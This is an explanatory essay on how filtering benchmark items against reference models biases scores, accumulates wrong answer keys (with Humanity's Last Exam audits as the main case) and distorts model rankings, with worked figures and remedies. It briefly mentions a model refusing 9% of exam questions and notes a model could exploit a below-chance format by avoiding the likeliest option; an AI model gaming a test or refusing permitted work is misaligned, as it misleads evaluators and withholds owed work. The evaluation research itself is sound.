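The builder runs the model once on every item and keeps the items it fails. On average, this leaves 800 × 0.1 = 80 easy items and 200 × 0.8 = 160 hard ones. Its score on these 240 items is 0%, because the builder dropped every item the model solved. If the same model tries them again, it will solve about 72 of the easy items and 32 of the hard ones, or 104 of 240 (43%).

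The score rose from 0% to 43% with the same model and the same items, which is an example of regression to the mean. The builder picked the items partly because the model was unlucky on them, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. Anyone who compared the two scores would mistake the rise for a big improvement in the model. The test did become harder, since the model had scored 76% on the full pool, but a third of the remaining items are easy.

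The remedy is to give the model several attempts at each item. The table shows what happens with three.

| Rule for keeping an item | Easy items kept | Hard items kept | Score at selection | Score on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails its only attempt | 80 | 160 | 0% | 43% |
| Model fails at least two of three | 22 | 179 | 16% | 28% |
| Model fails all three | 1 | 102 | 0% | 21% |

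Requiring three failures leaves about 103 items, nearly all of them hard, and the fresh score is close to the model's true rate of 20% on hard items. But the builder loses almost half of the hard items, because the model sometimes solves them. Allowing one success in three keeps most of those but lets in 22 easy items. I expect most builders with a small pool to prefer that rule.

Under the strictest rule, the builder can drop an item as soon as the model solves it, so the second run covers only 240 items and the third only 136. The three runs then take 1,376 attempts instead of 3,000.

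The example depends heavily on how reliable the model is on easy items. If it solved them with probability 0.99, a single attempt would admit only 8 of them, and the fresh score would be 24%. Repeating attempts helps only if the results can differ. Some builders set a model to always pick its most likely next word, so a second run mostly repeats the first. A failure can still be a fluke of one trained copy of the model, as Bartolo and colleagues found when they retrained theirs.

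Whichever rule the builder uses, the reference model's published score should come from fresh runs that were not used to choose the items. Averaging several of these runs also makes the score steadier.

### The same mistake in reverse

Developers who tune a model for a benchmark often make the opposite error. They try many prompts and report the best score. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts on the same 200 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 76% by luck.

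Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose a method, SIREN, to avoid it. After the prompt search, SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and makes many random splits of a pool of items that the search never used. In each split, one part determines each prompt's weight and the other supplies the scores. The reported result is the average over all the splits.

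SIREN also calculates how uncertain this average is. A different sample of items would have changed both the prompts' scores and their weights, but the usual error bars for a winning prompt don't account for the change in weights. In experiments on MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, Zhang and colleagues found that reporting the winning prompt's own score can be too optimistic and can even change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beats the default one.

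Their results are about choosing prompts, so they don't measure the bias from choosing items. That bias is also in the opposite direction, since a builder who selects items the model failed gets a score that is too low. In both cases, the fix is to choose with one set of results and report another. This is easier in one respect for a benchmark builder, who can keep the same items and only needs new attempts from the model.

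### How screening collects wrong answer keys

Fresh attempts don't help when the answer key is wrong, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong every time. In a separate hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, 30 have wrong keys. The model solves each of the 970 sound items with probability 0.8 and always "fails" the other 30.

After one screen, about 194 sound items remain, along with all 30 items with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%. A second, independent screen leaves about 39 sound items and the same 30 bad ones, which raises the share to 44%. A third would raise it to 79%.

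In general, if a share *w* of the keys is wrong and the model solves sound items with probability *p*, the share after *k* screens is

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

A stronger reference model makes this worse. With *p* = 0.95, a single screen would already raise the share of wrong keys to 38%. Adversarial NLI showed the same trend when its reference models improved.

These figures rest on strong assumptions, including that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If it did so 10% of the time, perhaps because it shared a common misconception with the writer, the shares after one and two screens would be 12% and 39%, which is hardly better.

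The assumption that all sound items are equally easy matters more. If the model could never solve 100 of them, those 100 would also survive every screen, and items with wrong keys could never make up more than 30 out of 130, or 23%. A pool with many truly hard items is therefore partly protected. The danger is greatest when the model can solve nearly every sound item, which is also when builders most want to screen.

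Someone therefore has to check the keys, preferably after the first screen, when only 224 items are left instead of 1,000. If the checkers find 20 of the 30 wrong keys and remove those items, the share of wrong keys falls to about 5%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) followed this order, with models first and human reviewers second. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from questions by nearly 1,000 experts. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

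Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each question for *Humanity's Last Exam* on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before it could be submitted. They also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

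Even with that allowance, lucky guesses can disqualify a question that none of the models can answer. If a question had five options and all six models guessed independently, two or more would be right about a third of the time, and the question would fail the screen. But only 24% of the final questions are multiple choice, so the stricter rule covered most of the benchmark.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these questions and helped the writers improve them, and then the organizers and expert reviewers made the final selection. This left 2,700 public questions, plus a private set for detecting models that had memorized the public ones.

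Regression to the mean was small here. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished benchmark and o1 scored 8.0%, although both had helped to screen the questions. Phan and colleagues attribute such nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers and lucky guesses, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Four to six models attempted each question, so an easy one was unlikely to pass the screen because every model happened to get it wrong.

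But using several models does nothing to stop wrong answer keys. The screen let through about 19% of the 70,000 attempts, so it could have multiplied the share with wrong keys by up to 5.4. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would have made up 16% of the questions sent to review. The 3% is hypothetical, since nobody seems to have measured the real figure, but it shows that even careful contributors could have produced a pool with many wrong keys.

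The reviewers could not easily find these mistakes. They did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and few questions at the edge of expert knowledge can be checked that quickly. The prizes also rewarded questions that defeated the models, so contributors who had made an honest mistake were encouraged when their questions passed the screen.

### Corrections, an audit and a reply

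The organizers paid the public to report errors until March 2025. In April they removed questions with errors that people had correctly flagged, along with questions that were easy to look up. They identified the second group by finding questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, then checking each one by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions with good ones from a reserve and fixed the benchmark at 2,500 questions, and the models' scores barely changed.

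In July 2025 FutureHouse, a lab that develops AI for science, published an audit of Humanity's Last Exam. Using human review and AI analysis, it concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that conflicted with the published literature or were misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

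Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. Their review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement with about 18%. That figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because sometimes only one knows the old paper or basic concept that justifies an answer.

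That is a fair point, and it explains a good part of the gap between 18% and 29%. But a single reviewer may also be the only person to notice a real mistake. Even by the organizers' figures, more than one answer in seven is in dispute, which is a lot for a test on which the best models scored under 10% at first.

### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, a team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, published a larger audit covering all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, *HLE-Verified*). Outside experts judged each problem, its answer and its explanation separately. Several models also made eight attempts at each question, to find cases where their answers strongly conflicted with the answer key. In-house experts then made the final decision.

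They accepted 668 questions as they were. For the faulty ones, two independent teams proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are "uncertain", for example because specialists disagreed or the answer depends on an unstated convention.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which plays no part in scoring, so more than 668 questions already had correct answers. We can work out how many questions had a revised problem or answer from the results below, because each model's gain on the whole benchmark should equal its gain on those questions multiplied by their share. For five of the seven models, this gives about 26% of the text-only questions.

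| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
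| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

All seven models gained 30 to 40 points on the revised questions, meaning those where the problem or the answer changed. After correction, they also did better on these questions than on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 52.5% on the revised questions and 43.3% overall, averaged over five runs per question. We would expect this if many of the revised questions had passed the screen because of a wrong answer key and were otherwise fairly ordinary.

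Another possible explanation is that some corrected keys are wrong in the models' favor. Models proposed repairs, and Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers as evidence about which keys were wrong. They say that experts made the final decisions, but a tired expert may lean toward an answer that several models agree on. An audit in which the experts never saw the models' answers would show whether this happened.

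The models scored between 8% and 20% on these questions before correction, so the assumption that a model always misses a faulty item is slightly too strong. Some revisions fixed notation or an unclear problem without changing the answer key, which was already correct, and a model may sometimes repeat the writer's mistake.

The errors vary by subject. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at first, 38% of the answers in biology and medicine and 37% of those in mathematics were invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide the validity of most answers. In computer science, nearly all the faulty problem statements had defects in notation or terminology.

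Some answer keys were plainly wrong. One question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Other cases are more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question asks how many proposals are accepted if the same model does both jobs. The corrected answer is all of them, which is true in theory. The original answer was slightly fewer, because the two steps run different calculations on the chip and round numbers differently. An engineer who had seen this happen could defend the original answer, and the real fault may be that the question didn't specify theory or practice.

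The corrections left the order of the models the same, except that they broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. The faulty version of HLE was therefore nearly as good for ranking these models, but its estimates of how much of the test a model could solve were off by about 8 to 12 points.

### Finding the bad items without checking them all

Full audits by experts are expensive, but a model's stated confidence could help decide which questions to check first. Zhai and colleagues found that this confidence was lower on questions with faulty problem statements and rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, after the statements were repaired. That difference is too small to show that any single question is faulty.

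Comparing which models solve an item can also help identify faulty items. For example, an item may be faulty if weak models solve it more often than strong ones. Stanford HAI describes a method based on such patterns in which up to 84% of the flagged items proved faulty. It also says that the share of invalid questions on nine common benchmarks ranges from 2% to 42% and is highest on GSM8K.

The chart behind those last figures is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 *most suspicious* items that are faulty. If it means that here, the 42% for GSM8K is 21 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious, and the error rate for the whole benchmark could be far lower.

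### Scores on HLE in 2026

The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 25.3% in August 2025. By 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview held the top score, at 46.4%, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code, according to a summary of its results also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

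The testing firm Artificial Analysis later measured Claude Fable 5 at 53%, the highest score the firm had recorded, even though the model refused to answer 9% of the questions (*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* covers these refusals). Anthropic has since updated the model, most recently in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the best score today is probably higher.

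These scores are closer to the highest achievable score than they look. Suppose 26% of the questions are faulty, and a perfect model matches the answer key on 15% of those, about as often as the models in the table did. It would then score only about 78% on the original benchmark, so a model that scores 65% would have about 13 points left to gain, not 35. The true limit could be lower, because this estimate treats all the "uncertain" questions as sound, or higher, if some of the revisions were unnecessary.

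The organizers have since launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections and new questions. This should reduce the share of bad answer keys, but scores will need a date because the questions will keep changing.

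## Are the problems also hard for other models, and is the comparison fair?

Builders of a new round usually claim that its problems are harder for models in general, and they publish a ranking of models on those problems. Either the claim or the ranking can be wrong even if the other is right. Suppose models X, Y and Z score 90%, 85% and 80% on a pool of problems, and the builders keep the ones that X tends to get wrong. On the new test, X scores 40%, Y 45% and Z 35%. The test is harder for all three models, but X now ranks below Y.

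The new order could still be right, because the harder questions may need a skill that Y is better at. The builders can check this by filtering the same pool again with Y or Z as the reference model. If X comes first on those versions, it probably lost its place because the builders used it as the filter.

### Eighteen filters for the same four tests

Phang and colleagues ran this kind of check with 18 models, using the AFLite algorithm. Their four tests were MultiNLI and SNLI, which cover inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They used each model as the filter for each test, then scored all 18 on every filtered version. They trained the scored models separately from the filters and averaged over three training runs and three filtering runs, so a fluke in one trained copy had little effect on the results.

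On all four tests, a stronger filter led to lower scores for all models, including those unrelated to the filter. Scores on the two inference tests fell close to chance, while most models stayed far above chance on the common-sense tests.

A few of the weakest models were an exception and did slightly better as the filters got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be because weak models rely on crude rules of thumb. A weak filter keeps the items that break those rules, so other weak models fail them too. A strong filter solves some of these items and removes them.

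The rankings were less consistent. On the inference tests, the order of the models changed from filter to filter, even excluding cases where the tested model and the model used for filtering started from the same pretrained model. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the exact order varied.

When a model took a test filtered with its own base model, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. The weakest models couldn't fall because they were already at the bottom.

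### Noise near the guessing level

Some of this reshuffling may be harmless noise. After the strongest filters, every model scored between about 35% and 45% on the inference tests, where guessing would score 33%. With 18 models within 10 points of each other, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, and it fits the results on the common-sense tests, where scores stayed further from chance and the order was more stable.

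However, noise can't explain why models only fell when the problems were filtered with their own base model, since it should have moved some of them up. The unstable rankings and the penalty for the reference model are therefore probably separate issues, and raising scores above chance would fix only the instability.

People also disagreed more about the items that survived the filters. Five people had labeled each item in MultiNLI and SNLI, and an item was valid only if at least three of them agreed, so the lowest possible agreement is 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MultiNLI test, 87.2% on the items that survived the weakest filter, and 73.2% on those that survived the strongest. The decline on SNLI was nearly the same.

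As a result, the comparison between models depends heavily on the most disputed items. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict how people's labels split. That would suit natural language inference, where people often disagree for good reasons, but not math problems with one right answer.

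### The same bias in items that people wrote

Phang and colleagues also tested a range of models on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. They trained the models only on standard data, such as SNLI and MultiNLI for the inference items. On round 1 of Adversarial NLI, about half the models performed at chance, and the stronger ones did clearly better. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models rose above chance. So the later rounds were also hard for models that had played no part in building the dataset.

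RoBERTa, the reference model for rounds 2 and 3, scored well below chance on both. Phang and colleagues had trained a new copy of it on less data than the original reference models had been trained on, so the people who wrote the problems must have found some weaknesses that RoBERTa models share. On AdversarialQA, too, questions written against stronger models were harder for nearly every model, and there were signs that the reference model lost additional accuracy.

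This evidence is more limited than the evidence on filtering. Only two of the reference models from these projects, BERT and RoBERTa, were among the models tested. The team also couldn't repeat the experiment with another reference model, because people would have had to write thousands of new items. Phang and colleagues conclude that builders should test many models and avoid using the reference model to measure difficulty. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about the two reference models for BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

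### Why a vote can only hurt the voter

Li showed that a model's own vote can never raise its score, even on a panel of several models. With a small panel, we can calculate exactly how much score the model loses.

This example uses four models, A, B, C and D, and keeps an item if fewer than two of them solve it. The table shows six invented items and what happens to each if an outside model, U, replaces A.

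| Item | How many of B, C and D solve it | A | U | Result if A votes | Result if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Kept | Dropped |
| 4 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Dropped | Kept |
| 5 | 1 | Right | Right | Dropped | Dropped |
| 6 | 2 | Right | Wrong | Dropped | Dropped |

If A votes, the test consists of items 1, 2 and 3, and A scores 1 out of 3. If U votes instead, it consists of items 1, 2 and 4, and A scores 2 out of 3. The only difference is that the second test replaces item 3, which A gets wrong, with item 4, which A gets right.

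To put this in general terms, let *s* be A's score when A votes and *s*′ its score when U votes instead. Suppose *e* items are on the test only if A votes, *l* items only if U votes, and the test has *n* items when A votes. Then

*s*′ − *s* = (*e* *s*′ + *l* (1 − *s*′)) / *n*.

Neither term can be negative, so *s*′ is never lower than *s*. In the example, *e* and *l* are both 1, *n* is 3 and *s*′ is 2/3, so the difference is 1/3.

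The proof covers only the case where the published score comes from the same answers that decided the vote. The penalty's size depends on the panel, so Li measured it on random panels drawn from archived results. On BigCodeBench, a member lost 4.07 points in a panel of 8 models and 0.39 in a panel of 96. On MMLU, the penalties were larger, at about 6.5 points with 8 models and 1 point with 64.

A penalty of 4 to 6 points can change a ranking, since it is larger than the gap between the first and sixth models on GPQA Diamond. Larger panels reduce the penalty, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench, while an eightfold increase on MMLU, from 4 models to 32, cut it only about fivefold.

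### Fresh answers remove only part of the penalty

Part of the penalty is regression to the mean, and collecting new answers from the model should remove that part. BigCodeBench allows a partial test of this because every task has two versions, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a short instruction in ordinary language. Li let panels of 8 models vote with their answers to the detailed version, then scored them on the short version.

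The panel members still lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used in the vote. The penalty also fell to about a third for other panel sizes and with the two versions swapped. So part of the penalty reflects lasting weaknesses that the panel's choice of tasks exposes. The remaining penalty might be larger with fresh answers to the *same* version, because those would also reflect any weakness specific to that version.

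### Relatives of the reference models

If a model's weaknesses last, closely related models may share them. To check for this, Li grouped models by name into lines, such as Llama or Qwen. For each of seven lines, Li used one panel of eight models that included four from that line. A comparison panel kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models from other lines. Li then scored other models from the line being tested, none of which had voted on either panel.

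Models lost 0.66 points on average when their own line made up half the panel. The effect was detectable for six of the seven lines, all but Mistral, but it was always below one point and much smaller than the penalty for voting. A builder who used eight varied models hardly needs to worry about it, but one who used a single model in effect has a panel made up entirely of one line.

MMLU-Pro's panel was unbalanced, since half of its eight models were versions of Llama 2. Archived MMLU results exist for five of the eight. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five did 1.68 points worse than outside models of similar overall ability. None of the 53,130 possible groups of five from a set of comparable outside models had so large a shortfall. The five differed widely, from 5.36 points worse than expected for Llama-2-13b to 1.06 points better for Yi-6B.

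On MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options, Li estimated a similar shortfall of 1.57 points. But about one in seven of the comparison groups did at least as badly on these questions, so the shortfall may not be unusual.

### How much of the ranking changes?

Li also ranked 75 models on all the MMLU questions and again on the kept ones. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 swapped places, while random subsets of the same size produced only 16 to 39 swaps. The distortion is less serious than that difference suggests, because many of the models that swapped were weak ones that scored near chance on the kept questions. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped, about what random subsets produced.

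When Li added 79 models that developers had built from the panel's members, 36 swaps in rank were too large for the choice of questions to explain. In every one, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. These results match Phang and colleagues' findings that filtering scrambles the order of models scoring near chance and puts the reference models' relatives at a disadvantage.

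MMLU-Pro removed faulty questions after the panel had voted, and the released data don't show at which stage each question was removed, so Li can't attribute every swap to the panel. Matching the kept questions with others of similar difficulty and with the same answer letters explained some but not all of the extra swaps among unrelated models.

BigCodeBench-Hard did better, selecting hard items without obviously distorting the ranking. Li found no pair of models whose order had clearly reversed between the full benchmark and the hard subset, and the number of apparent swaps was within the range for random subsets. This fits the simulations, since the subset's builders had used the whole leaderboard as their panel.

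### Near-ties depend on the choice of items

Even in benchmarks built without a reference model, some items suit one family of models better than another. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured how much this affects rankings on five benchmarks. For each item, they estimated how much performance differed between families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma after adjusting for the models' general ability. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest differences, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty.

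To avoid circularity, the researchers split the models by owner, meaning the person or organization that published them. They chose items using results from models belonging to half of the owners, and scored only models from the other half. Then they swapped the halves.

The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of model pairs from different families switching order. But models that started within one percentage point of each other often swapped places. On MMLU-Pro, 47.1% of these near-tied pairs did so, compared with 18.5% on random selections of problems of the same length and difficulty. MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and HellaSwag showed the same pattern, but on WinoGrande the careful selection reordered no more pairs than a random one.

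Zheng and Yang did not test whether a reference model caused any of this. The effect was large on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which had not been through a filter like MMLU-Pro's, and absent on WinoGrande, which AFLite had filtered heavily. No model family gained consistently across benchmarks. Their results do show that the choice of items can reverse a one-point lead without changing the general order, so a small bias from a reference model could do the same.

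### Filtered against one model, open to a better one

A reference model can also distort the comparison by being too weak. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, aiming to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone.

One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform *various* everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code will recognize the first phrase as real law and can pick it without seeing the question.

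Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for every question in eight random orders, with the question hidden, and removed any question for which it chose correctly at least five times. A model that guessed would do this only 2.7% of the time. The filter left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing.

By this measure the exam was clean, but GPT-5.6, which took no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5% on the kept questions with the questions hidden. The table compares the kept questions with those the filter removed. Most of the table's scores come from a sample of 600 questions, but the hidden-question scores on kept questions cover nearly the whole set.

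| Model | Question hidden, removed | Question hidden, kept | Question shown, removed | Question shown, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 80.0% | 20.4% | 80.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 23.7% | 79.0% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.5% | 25.7% | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 32.0% | 90.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.9% | 51.5% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

The filter found real clues, because other models could also answer most of the removed questions with the question text hidden. But it could detect only the clues that Haiku was able to use. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions have an obvious clue, 300 have a subtle one and 400 have none. With the questions hidden, a weak model that can use only the obvious clues gets those 300 right and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, so it scores 47.5%. Once the builder removes the 300 questions with obvious clues,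 it scores 25%. A strong model that can also use the subtle clues still scores 57% on the remaining 700, with 300 right answers from clues and 100 from guessing.

With the questions visible, the kept ones were much harder than the removed ones for every model except GPT-5.6. The last two columns of the table show that GPT-5.6's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 5.5 points on the removed questions and 21.8 on the kept ones. Much of the larger lead may come from better knowledge of the law, but some could come from clues that the filter took away from weaker models and left for GPT-5.6. The filter does not seem to have been especially unfair to Haiku in this condition, since Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by about as much.

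### Could something else explain GPT-5.6's score?

A model can score above 25% without understanding the questions if it favors one answer position and the right answer is there more than a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A for 92% of the questions, and A was right for 29% of them, which gave it a score of 29.2%. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its position preference alone. For GPT-5.6 this was 25.0%, so position preference explains none of its score above 25%. When Ovcharov moved the right answer to each of the four positions in turn, GPT-5.6 still got about half of a 400-question sample right.

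Memory is harder to rule out because the exam and its answers had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov asked three models to fill in a missing wrong option, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost exactly in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the exam. But when the question text was hidden, they did no better on those items. Ovcharov didn't test GPT-5.6 this way, so the evidence that it wasn't remembering answers is indirect.

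However, the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.6 alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% on the kept questions without seeing them, and GPT-5.4 scored 34.9%. Most other models scored close to what their answering habits alone would produce. Ovcharov tested only one exam and one filter, so other weak filters may leave fewer clues.

Changing the format sometimes works better than filtering. In LEXam, a test based on Swiss law exams, the options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the list in the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% on it with the question hidden. But replacing the wrong options in the Ukrainian exam with true statements of law from other questions lowered Sonnet's score to 16.8% on a small sample. That is far enough below chance that a model could exploit it by learning to avoid the option that looks most suitable.

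### Builders who report the bias themselves

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks*, its December 2025 announcement of FrontierScience, a benchmark of difficult science questions. OpenAI wrote that the builders had discarded some tasks that its internal models solved, and that the benchmark was probably "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". According to *FrontierScience* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, a question that the models answered correctly had to be updated before it could count as valid.

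OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first, scoring 77% on 100 short-answer questions in the style of science Olympiads, against 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so this is effectively a tie. If the bias does affect GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model may be ahead. But OpenAI didn't name the internal models or estimate the size of the bias, so nobody can correct the score. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, also graded the answers. That should matter little for short answers, but it could favor OpenAI's models on the longer research tasks.

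Some checks for this kind of bias have found little. *Benchmark^2* (2026) used one set of models to select items that separate models well, then tested whether three other models kept their ranks on the shorter benchmark. Their ranks stayed the same in mathematics and moved by about one place on average in other subjects. This is weak evidence, because all three were versions of Qwen 2.5 and the items were not selected because a particular model had failed them.

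### Which remedies are worth the trouble?

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Li recommends that builders name the panel's members and the model line each belongs to, state the rule and how it treats ties, and publish each model's result on each item. Readers can then see whether a low score belongs to a reference model or one of its relatives. Disclosure doesn't make the score fairer, but others need it to measure the problem.

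Builders should also list reference models separately, as Li suggests, and score them on fresh answers. A separate listing is better than correcting their scores, because the size of the penalty varies from model to model. This is awkward when the reference models are also the strongest available, since most readers want to compare those models. A builder who filters problems with the top five models has no fair way to rank those five on the resulting benchmark.

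A larger panel reduces the influence of any one model, but not of a whole line of models if the added members come from that line. In Li's simulations, the share of the penalty that came from a member's relatives did not shrink as panels grew. Li found that a varied panel reduces the disadvantage for one line, but did not test whether the resulting ranking is more accurate. Ovcharov also advises filtering with models from several companies, even though fewer questions will survive.

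Even a balanced panel of models can produce a test aimed mostly at the ones that fail most easily. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a test made of questions that draw biased answers from chatbots. Its builders wanted 50 questions per target model for each of three topics, but GPT-4.1 mini rarely gave biased answers and supplied fewer. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to make up some of the shortfall.

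The strictest remedy is to split the models into halves by owner, choose items with one half and score only the other, as Zheng and Yang did, so that no model helps choose its own test. But the two halves then take different tests, so models from different halves can't be compared directly. Splitting by owner may also leave related models in both halves, because many people publish their own versions of Llama. Li considers it an open question how much bias remains as a result. For a benchmark with a single public set of items, it seems more practical to choose items with a varied panel of models and keep some strong models out of the panel, including at least one from a model family that isn't in it.

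## How can one check that difficulty rises from round to round?

One can check whether a new round is harder than the last by comparing the scores of held-out models, which weren't used to choose or revise the items. The reference model's score isn't a reliable check because it falls whenever the builder drops items the model solved. If the items were coin tosses to guess, dropping the ones it guessed correctly would lower its score to 0%, but the remaining tosses would be no harder for any other model.

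### Six precautions

To compare rounds, builders need to take six steps, each of which prevents a particular false conclusion:

1. Keep the items and answer keys from every round. If only the latest round survives, new models never take the old test, and their low scores can look like a loss of ability.
2. Run the same held-out models on all rounds. Otherwise, a weakness of the reference model can pass for general difficulty. Open-weight models are the safest choice, because a company may change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.
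3. Have the same kind of people answer items from all rounds. Without human scores, vague questions can pass for hard ones. And if experts answer one round and casual volunteers the next, a change of people can look like a change in the items.
4. Collect several fresh answers to each item from every model. With a single run, luck can look like a difference between rounds.
5. Check the answer keys in every round, ideally with reviewers who don't know which round an item comes from. Wrong keys lower every model's score, so the round with more of them seems harder.
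6. Set aside a random sample of the drafts before the reference model sees them, and test the held-out models on that sample too. Otherwise, builders may credit their screening for difficulty that came from new source material.

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark. The agent can test its drafts on some models, but the system blocks its requests to the held-out ones. Once the agent has finished, the system collects new answers from all the models and reports how often the substitute ranks two models correctly, with separate results for pairs the agent had worked with and pairs that include a held-out model. The goal is to preserve a ranking rather than raise difficulty, but a builder could split each new round's results in the same way.

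Collecting more answers per item makes a model's score more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose a round has 200 items, and a model solves each item in one half 90% of the time and each item in the other half 20% of the time. Its score from one run has a standard error of 3.5 points. Five runs reduce this to 2.7 points, but no number of runs can bring it below 2.5, because the 200 items are only a sample of those the builders could have written.

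### Measuring the rise in one unit

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing rounds, because a model near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, avoids this by placing the ability of solvers and the difficulty of items on one scale. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, the probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

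A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Rearranged, the formula gives ability minus difficulty as ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the chance of solving the item.

The theory normally gives every item its own difficulty. For a rough comparison, we can treat each round as having a single difficulty and use a model's score as *P*. Here are three invented models on two rounds:

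| Model | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Gap, round 1 | Gap, round 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out model A | 80% | 50% | 1.39 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| Held-out model B | 60% | 27% | 0.41 | −0.99 | 1.40 |
| Reference model | 80% | 10% | 1.39 | −2.20 | 3.58 |

The models haven't changed, so the shifts come from the items. Both held-out models shifted by about 1.4 units, which is our estimate of how much harder round 2 is. The reference model shifted by about 3.6 units, so about 2.2 units of its shift are specific to it. With only the general rise in difficulty, it would have scored 50%, like model A.

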